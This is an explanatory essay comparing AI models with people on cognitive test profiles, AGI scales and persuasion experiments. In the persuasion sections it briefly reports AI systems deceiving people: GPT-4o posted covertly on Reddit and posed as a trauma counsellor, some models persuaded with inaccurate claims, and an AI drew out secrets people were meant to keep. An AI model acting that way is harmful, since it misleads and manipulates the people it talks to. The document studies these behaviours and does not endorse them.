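Every part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale uses norms from the same population, so scores on different parts can be compared. Psychologists give the test to one person at a time and combine the results into index scores with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, turned the questions into prompts and had clinical psychologists score the models' answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

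They did not calculate the jaggedness index, but their scores are enough to calculate it. The table covers the six models that could also take the visual tests, and it uses the model names from the follow-up paper, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Jaggedness index |
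|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 2.0 |

A typical person would have an index of about 0.6 on three tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the least uneven of the six models, had an index more than three times as high. If human scores follow a bell curve that far out, only about 1 person in 60,000 would be as uneven. All six models were strong with words and digits and weak with pictures, although three competing companies had built them. Six very uneven people would probably differ in their strengths and weaknesses.

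Some of the unevenness comes from the way the researchers adapted the test. In one working-memory task, a psychologist reads out a string of digits and the person must repeat it, sometimes backwards. The model gets the digits as text, and they stay available while it answers. A person with the digits on a sheet of paper would do very well too. But leaving out working memory doesn't make the models look more human. On the other two scores alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's index is 2.1, compared with 0.52 for a typical person.

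The researchers couldn't give any of the models a full IQ score, because a model can't arrange coloured blocks by hand and there was no fair way to give it the timed pencil-and-paper tests of processing speed. Gemini Nano, a small text-only model built to run on phones, scored only 89 for verbal comprehension and 95 for working memory, so even in 2024 not every model had superhuman verbal scores.

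These results are now out of date. For their follow-up, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote harder questions, including a puzzle about balanced scales that required the same algebra whether it was presented in words or in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 46 per cent on the word version and 31 per cent on the picture version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90 and 69 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97 per cent on both.

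The paper concludes that the models' skill at organising what they see has remained "largely stagnant", but this fits the newest scores badly. On the task of spotting what is missing from a picture, accuracy rose from 53 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 63 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models still do worse on this task than on the verbal tasks, where several scores have reached 100 per cent. We don't know whether they do worse than people, because the researchers scaled the new questions against other models and gave no human norms.

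### Ten domains and one total

Intelligence tests for people skip abilities that nearly every adult has, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to cover these as well. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

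| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These are the newest official scores. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses these scores for its frontier model. The scores don't cover the best models of late 2026 or show the rate of progress since GPT-5.

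A third of the rise from 27 to 57 came from visual and auditory processing, which the scored version of GPT-4 could not do at all. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* lists image and audio support among the main improvements, along with mathematics and the amount of text the model could handle at once. Adding image and audio support is useful, but it is a different sort of progress from learning calculus.

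The most striking entry is the zero for long-term memory storage. GPT-5 could not take in new information one day and reliably use it the next, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a form of "amnesia". A well-known human case is Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953 but could still hold a sensible conversation. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reported that he had an IQ of 112 but scored 67 on a memory scale with the same average of 100, a gap of three standard deviations.

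Developers work around the missing memory by giving a model a very long text to read, such as a whole codebase, each time it starts work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness and will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Another is to let a model look up facts because it often misremembers them. People also rely on notebooks and libraries, so whether a workaround counts as a defect depends partly on whether we are testing the model alone or the product that people use.

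Two features of the scoring make the profile hard to compare with a person's. First, a model can earn at most 10 points in any domain. GPT-5 got 10 for mathematics, and a model that solves research problems would get the same score, so the table shows how far a system falls short of an educated adult but not how far it is ahead. Second, the points aren't standard scores based on a measured spread of human results, so we can't calculate a jaggedness index or say how many people would get 4 out of 10 for visual processing.

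*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to simply averaging scores across domains, because a very high score in one can make up for a zero in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend reporting the score for each domain, since a system with a total of 90 could still have no long-term memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would have given GPT-5 a total of zero.

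The total also depends on the weights. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 for the other domains. If the first three domains together carried half the weight instead of three tenths, its total would rise from 57 to 68. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that the proponents can't revise the list of domains to suit themselves, because Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory fixes it, but points out that they still had to choose the weights, the rule for combining scores, and how to adapt tests for people to machines.

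### Profiles built from the demands of each task

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start instead with the questions. They rate each question's demands on 18 dimensions, from logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science to understanding other minds. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses a language model to assign ratings from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. The model follows written instructions with worked examples.

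The method then estimates a model's ability from how its success rate falls as the demand rises. If a model usually succeeds at questions that need level 3 logical reasoning and usually fails at level 4, its ability lies between the two. Suppose a model's abilities on four dimensions are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the question needs level 4 on the second dimension and the model has only level 2, and its level 4 on the third dimension doesn't make up for that.

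Zhou and colleagues applied this to 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Their logical and mathematical reasoning depended more on whether they had learned to work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers associate this method with mathematics and code, but surprisingly it also mattered more for understanding other minds and social situations, and improved that skill at least on written questions.

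*Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the work also helps explain why some studies find that AI can reason and others don't. The studies used tests that demanded different levels of the same ability, so both findings could be right about the same model.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* adapted the method to six AI systems and 19,535 questions. Performance varied more between abilities than between different companies' models. The systems were strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning and in keeping track of objects that are out of sight. As with the Wechsler scores, AI systems from rival companies had similar strengths and weaknesses.

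The questions were too easy to measure the strengths properly. None required level 5 in any ability, and 97 per cent required only level 1 or 2 in language. The researchers intended level 1 to be within reach of most adults and level 5 within reach of only a small minority. But they had no human results to check this against, and they don't claim that the levels match any fixed share of the population. A model at level 4 in language and level 2 in planning is uneven on this scale, but we can't yet say whether a person would be.

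### What it takes to match people at everything

Google DeepMind has designed a study that would supply the missing human results. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

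Under the proposal, researchers would first give an AI system a wide range of tests, kept private so that it couldn't have seen the questions in training. They would then give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. This would address both the mixed yardsticks and the hand-picked tests in the Gemini example.

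The profiles in Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* are still hypothetical, because many of the tests needed to produce them don't exist. The paper announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. These include some of the abilities we would most like to compare between AI and people.

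One of the hypothetical systems beats the median person on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe it as able to match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the human sample, which sounds like an average person. In fact it would be unusual. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the probability of being above the median on all $n$ faculties would be

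$$\frac{1}{n+1},$$

or one in 11 for ten faculties. Ten out of every 11 people would fail this test of general intelligence on at least one faculty. A system could therefore be as capable and as even as most individuals and still fall short of it. The same goes for the 100-point standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, who say that it represents a "highly proficient" adult who has mastered every domain.

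### People and models on four shared scales

In September 2026 researchers used existing benchmark scores to put people and AI models on the same scales. They started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which describes each model with one number. Most people solve nearly all of the easier visual puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the reverse. A single number can't represent this difference because it would put one side ahead on both.

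They therefore gave each test-taker $i$ four abilities, $\theta_{i1}$ to $\theta_{i4}$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $d_b$, a score $c_b$ that anyone could get by guessing, and four positive weights $a_{bk}$, which express how much each ability counts. In outline, the expected score is

$$c_b+(1-c_b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_k a_{bk}\theta_{ik}-d_b\right)}} .$$

The formula adds abilities together, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a test-taker needed every ability at once, but their calculations did not converge on a solution.

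The test-takers included AI models and nine tiers of people, from the average person to committees of experts. After fitting the statistical model, the researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models, late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, research mathematics | Above every human tier | Already passed |
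| Agentic work | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
| Older question answering | Reading and school science quizzes | Unknown | None |

This is the broadest picture we have of how current models compare with people, and it is clearly uneven. But the science row is less impressive than it looks. On one chemistry benchmark, experts scored 43 per cent and the best model 81 per cent. By this measure, every model since 2023 has been above every human tier, though nobody who used a chatbot in 2023 would have chosen it over a committee of scientists. A high score mostly depends on remembering facts from across a whole field, which a chemist who has spent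 20 years on catalysts has no reason to do.

In the row for older quizzes, the model ranks people above AI only because the data include few recent AI models. Hardly anyone has run those benchmarks on an AI model released since mid-2024, because AI models were already scoring about 90 per cent by then. The researchers made no forecast for this ability.

The human tiers also combine results from different people. Chemists took the chemistry benchmark and biologists took the biology benchmark, so a single AI model is being compared with an imaginary person who is an expert in every subject tested. The researchers also required each higher tier to be at least as good as the tiers below it on every ability, so an expert could never be worse at puzzles than a generalist. This is sensible for group averages, because human abilities correlate positively, but it rules out the uneven abilities that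 real experts often have.

The researchers needed such assumptions because they had so little data. Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the same calculation produced different versions of the four abilities. Requiring the human tiers to stay in order wasn't enough. The runs gave consistent results only when the researchers also assumed that each new release in a family of models would probably be better than the last. That assumption is usually right, but some of the steady progress in the results comes from it and not from the data.

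Even then, four of the ten runs differed from the rest, on average placing the human tiers much lower for agentic work and somewhat higher for fluid intelligence. In those four runs, the best AI models were still worse than the average person at abstract puzzles but were about to overtake every human tier at agentic work. These runs fit the benchmark scores as well as the other six did, so the scores can't be used to tell which placement is right.

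The forecasts in the table come from the six runs that agreed. They assume the trend of the previous year and a half continues in a straight line, and the 95 per cent ranges around the dates extend several more years, in some cases to 2035. The dates for agentic work are especially uncertain because its human scores come from only a handful of measurements. Better human data would help more than extra AI scores. If a few hundred people each took the puzzles, the science questions and the software tasks, researchers could replace the imaginary experts with real people and count how many are as uneven as the models.

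## Whether technical skill and persuasion go together in AI

By late 2026 there was little doubt about AI's technical skill, given the invariant subspace proof and the fact that the best models were ahead of human experts in scientific knowledge and about level with skilled generalists on long software tasks. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, note that from June 2024 to December 2025 the best scores rose from 1 to 41 per cent on research-level mathematics problems and from 32 to 65 per cent on fixing real software. To measure persuasion, researchers have to recruit people, ask their views, have an AI or a person talk to them, and then ask again.

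### Contests with human persuaders

In the first studies comparing the two, AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with a total of 17,422 participants, covering models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average gap between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

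The results behind that average varied far more than chance would explain. The choice of model, the topic and the format together accounted for 82 per cent of the differences, but with only 12 results, a handful of factors can fit almost any pattern. Four of the seven studies tested a single written message, so they provide little evidence about conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger contests between AI and human persuaders from October 2025 to May 2026, using newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about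 a neutral topic, and the persuasive effect is the shift in agreement compared with that group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

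The human opponents were skilled and had reason to try hard. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who competed over three weeks, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their old conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The last row of the table compares the coached debaters with the AI's results in the second experiment alone. In that comparison, the AI's lead before coaching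 was 6.0 points, so the gap shrank by about a third.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no exceptional individuals hidden by the averages. The highest of their 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader.

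In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, though the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

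Most of the change in participants' views didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later.

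### Winning by volume

AI had an obvious advantage in these contests because it could write much faster. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Over a whole conversation, that comes to roughly 1,900 words from the AI and fewer than 300 from a coached debater.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers limited some of the AI models to the debaters' speed and message length. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The conversations had as many turns as before, so the AI hadn't simply lost people's attention.

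The faster AI also made more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. When the AI was slower, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7.

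If this is right, AI persuades in these conversations mainly by recalling relevant facts and writing them up in readable prose very quickly. Those abilities are much closer to what makes a model good at science questions than to a politician's charm. The human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. People who expect technical and persuasive skill to conflict may be thinking of charm, which a model apparently doesn't need when it argues about policy by text.

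Still, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, even though coaching had added about 1.6, an increase of 54 per cent. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them on persuasion. Perhaps the debaters chose better facts or used them more skilfully. The experiment also changed the length and speed of messages together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

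Chen and colleagues found conflicting evidence in two experiments with 19,145 Americans on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. They told some models simply to persuade and others to persuade with information. Emphasising information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people who agreed from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but reduced GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, and the earlier GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive, while those that urged people to do something, such as signing a petition, were associated with much larger shifts in opinion. That last result is only a correlation, and a model may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone it has already persuaded. But the drop for GPT-5 comes from a randomised comparison and shows that a model can persuade well without relying on facts.

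Persuasion by volume and technical skill both draw on knowledge and fluent writing, but persuasion by volume doesn't require the care that makes mathematics correct. One false step ruins a proof, whereas participants in the British experiments were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was making things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

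### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Persuading someone to agree and persuading them to act may be separate skills. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A participant counted as having signed only after entering a name and email address on another website. In the first experiment, talking to a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a neutral chat did. In the second, which used different persuasion strategies, the increase was 19.7 points.

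How much a version of the AI changed people's attitudes had little relation to how many signatures it collected. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for collecting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine every technique collected the most signatures, raising signing by 23.7 points.

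One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already agreed with it. Arguments that persuade sceptics may have little effect on supporters, who need a reason to sign now.

The correlations are weak evidence. With 15 combinations, an observed correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55. All the strategies in the second experiment also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for anything to correlate with. The study makes it risky to assume that a model's success at changing opinions will carry over to behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the two skills are unrelated. It also had no human persuaders, so the only comparison we have between AI and people on changing behaviour is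 the charity experiment, in which the AI won easily.

### Other skills with people

Persuasion is only one social skill. AI models do well at several others when a test has right answers, but less well when they have to get someone to talk openly, stick to a position or maintain a relationship.

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2025 study by Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, who reported that models including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini outperformed people on five tests of emotional intelligence. It also cites a 2024 benchmark on which models trailed people substantially. On an empathy questionnaire in *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-4o scored 14 and psychology students scored about 44. But respondents report their own feelings on this questionnaire, so a model that denies having any will score low however well it treats people.

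A model can be good at identifying people's feelings but poor at comforting them. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, gave nine models questions about what people in various situations were feeling, and separately ranked how well the models talked to someone who was upset. GPT-5 came second on the questions in both Chinese and English, but last at conversation in Chinese and second to last in English. When a woman described an anniversary dinner for which her husband arrived late and without a gift, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered a structured set of options for talking to him. Another model, Doubao, identified what hurt her most, which was that he had remembered a colleague's wife's birthday.

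GPT-5's reply resembles the stereotype of the engineer who tries to fix a problem when someone wants sympathy. Across all nine models, the published averages for questions and conversation correlate at about −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate positive correlation, but these results show no sign of the strong links found between technical benchmarks. The researchers blame training that rewards the appearance of empathy. A preference for structured advice could also be stylistic, and a developer might change it without making the model more perceptive.

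Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 matched people at tracking false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony and other indirect remarks. But models can fail when someone rewords a familiar problem. Some of these mistakes come from a poor grasp of the physical world and have little to do with beliefs. For example, a model may not realise that a person can see into a transparent bag.

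*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a persuader must get a partner to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, while the partner knows only some of the facts. The partner will choose the intended proposal if the persuader reveals two specific facts, but will choose a different one if the persuader reveals everything. To decide which facts to reveal, the persuader has to learn what the partner knows and cares about.

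In the first version, the partner was a simple program that answered questions honestly but responded only to relevant facts. When the persuader could see the partner's knowledge and preferences, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 65 per cent of the time and people 22 per cent. When the persuader had to ask about these, o3 succeeded 6 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and people 29 per cent. People asked more questions than o3, which revealed about twice as many facts as they did. An older model, o1-preview, had shown the same weakness in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025).

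Then the researchers replaced the program with people playing the same role. When these people's preferences were hidden, o3 succeeded 51 per cent of the time and human persuaders 34 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When people argued from their own opinions instead, o3 again did better than the human persuaders, and the difference was clear when o3 could see some of those opinions in advance. As in the British experiments, o3 could persuade by supplying plenty of information, even when it hadn't worked out what its partner was thinking.

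These results need some caution because the researchers discarded 182 of the 413 role-play games, in which the partner's first choice didn't match the preferences they were supposed to have. Also, o3 dates from April 2025, so newer models may have learned to ask better questions. Even so, the game is a good example of an AI showing one skill without another that we would expect to go with it in a person.

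Language models tend to be soft bargainers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs designed to maximise their gains in the same trading game. The programs rejected many offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. Total gains could look similar despite these differences. A review of research in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) adds that people can exploit models by being persistent. It also describes a system that mediated well, drafting compromise statements that members of divided groups preferred to a human mediator's.

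An AI's results against human opponents depend on how people treat it as well as on how good it is. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play a game in groups of three, in which at least two players had to agree on how to share 12 points. The researchers labelled some players "AI", although every player was human. In groups where only some players had this label, those players earned about 18 per cent less than the others. They received smaller opening offers and did worse even in deals that all three players accepted. Telling participants that the "AI" was acting for a person made little difference.

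A real AI might therefore negotiate as skilfully as a person and still end up with less. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) cites mixed evidence on how people respond to AI negotiators. Some studies found close parallels with human negotiation, and others found important differences. Participants in the persuasion contests didn't know whether their partner was an AI, so any penalty for being one would have been smaller.

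**Relationships over time.** UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-year students at the University of British Columbia spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the diary. Although AI can out-argue a world champion debater, it was apparently worse company than an ordinary first-year student. But a classmate also offers the chance of a real friendship, which a chatbot can't offer however well it texts.

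AI can still keep people coming back. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) described a month-long trial in which the UK AI Security Institute varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with 3,500 people. Over the month, people wanted more of the AI's company but enjoyed it less. The emotional conversations lifted their mood at the time but brought no lasting benefit. Gausen also said that AI was superhuman at getting people to reveal secrets in games that rewarded them for keeping those secrets from an AI. So AI has some strong, unpleasant social skills, but they don't seem to come with the ability to make someone less lonely.

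People also show some of this unevenness, since their social and emotional abilities correlate only moderately. But gaps as large as those in AI systems would be odd in a person. One example is failing to learn what a partner wants while persuading people better than an expert does.

### Whether persuasion carries over to the real world

People in the experiments were paid to have a conversation. Most people ignore messages from strangers, so several writers doubt that AI's advantage in persuasion would hold outside a study.

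Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI. Republicans did about 90 per cent of the spending, but the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of the expected result if the advertisements had worked. One campaign sent voters text messages from a chatbot, and only 1.7 per cent replied. Foreign influence campaigns did no better. In OpenAI's first report on groups that used ChatGPT for this purpose, none of the five operations reached a real audience, and some replied to their own posts.

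Not all of this evidence concerns persuasion in conversation, which is what the experiments measured. Voters can't converse with an advertisement, even one made with AI, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The texting campaign is a fairer test. If the 1.7% of texted voters who replied had all had full conversations and shifted as much as participants in the British experiments (12.9 points), the average shift among all the voters texted would be 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points. An AI could therefore be as persuasive as the experiments indicate and still have no detectable effect on an election result.

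Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Cost estimates support this. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between getting a message to voters and getting them to accept it. According to Simon, they estimated the full cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. AI is cheaper, but by much less than the price of generating text would suggest.

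Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), a broader assessment published by the research organisation Forethought, places AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This seems to contradict the experiments, but Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies. Linch also gives more weight to the general impression that AI persuasion has had little effect in the world than to studies in artificial settings, and points out that the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound. Canvassers who are good at getting strangers to set up monthly donations may not be good at getting 20 pence.

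One reasonable reply comes from a field experiment described by Linch, in which researchers from Zurich secretly posted messages by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The AI did better than 98 per cent of human users. OpenAI's own test of the same model, which used hired raters, had put it at about the 78th percentile. OpenAI may have underestimated the AI partly because it was free to lie on the forum, where it posed as a trauma counsellor, for example. But the people on that forum had asked for an argument, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

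Hackenburg and colleagues reply that text is now an ordinary medium for politics, and that in earlier research, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They also argue that effects that last for months are hard to dismiss as participants telling researchers what they want to hear. They concede that access to people may matter more than skill, and that their persuaders and participants were strangers, so a friend or a family doctor might well be more persuasive than the AI.

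Both sides accept that AI is very persuasive once someone is listening, and that people rarely listen. The election evidence can't show whether AI is worse than people at getting a stranger to listen, because we don't know how many of the same voters would reply to a human volunteer. If volunteers got five times as many replies, the chatbot would lack a skill that good canvassers have, but it has no particular weakness if a 1.7 per cent reply rate is normal for any unknown number.

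Tadepalli thinks the answer matters beyond politics because it offers a rare chance to test whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to vaguer ones. The experiments are modest evidence that it can, since nobody can grade a conversation automatically. The disappointing campaigns are weaker evidence that it can't, because their results also depended on spam filters, distrust and the number of messages competing for a voter's time.

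### Both skills in the same models

No study seems to have tested a large set of models on both technical tasks and persuasion contests with people, so there is no measured correlation between the two skills to compare with those among technical benchmarks. de Wynter and Yuan (2025) used a similar design in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, testing the same models on debating and on understanding the debate. But understanding a debate isn't a technical skill like mathematics or programming.

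In Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model, raising agreement by 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a reputation as the best model for coding at its release. But Grok 4 came last despite scoring about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. With only four models, two unrelated skills would produce exactly the same ranking one time in 24.

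Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability have made models more persuasive. Their two experiments give this some support. Both included Grok 4, so other models can be compared against it. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. Google's lead grew from 1.4 to 2.9 points, and OpenAI's model went from 1.0 behind to 3.8 ahead. The average gain of 3.0 points fits the view that a single general capability improves all skills, but it is small enough to be due to chance. The experiments also differed, since models argued only against a higher minimum wage in the first and argued both sides in the second.

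Better general models do seem to persuade better in larger samples. Simon describes a 2025 study of 19 models in *Science*, in which bigger models were more persuasive but training specifically for persuasion mattered more. But size isn't the same as technical skill, and developers who build a bigger model usually improve its training too.

The best evidence so far that a single model can be both technically skilled and persuasive is indirect. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent winner in the British contests. In November 2025 its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, led all models on the length of task it could finish unaided half the time, which was almost five hours of a professional's work. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be much worse at such tasks. If it is at least as good, it combines strong technical skill with better persuasion than any of the 275 people who competed against AI in the first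 two experiments. By the earlier estimate, only about one person in 1,800 is in the top 1 per cent for both skills.

Nobody has done this study, perhaps because it would be expensive. In the British experiments, about 1,000 conversations were enough to measure a group's persuasive effect to within 1.5 points. Measuring thirty models that precisely would take 30,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each and £12 an hour, paying participants for their time in conversation would cost £84,000. Testing the same models on a mathematics benchmark would require no participants.

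## Whether training one skill costs another

People who want to master two skills are limited mainly by time. An AI model may have to trade one skill for another because the developer has a limited budget for computing power, data and staff, or because the model has a fixed number of weights. Even when the budget and weights are sufficient for both skills, the training method can damage one of them. A better method can prevent that damage, but it can't add capacity to a model whose weights are already fully used.

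### When a model runs out of room

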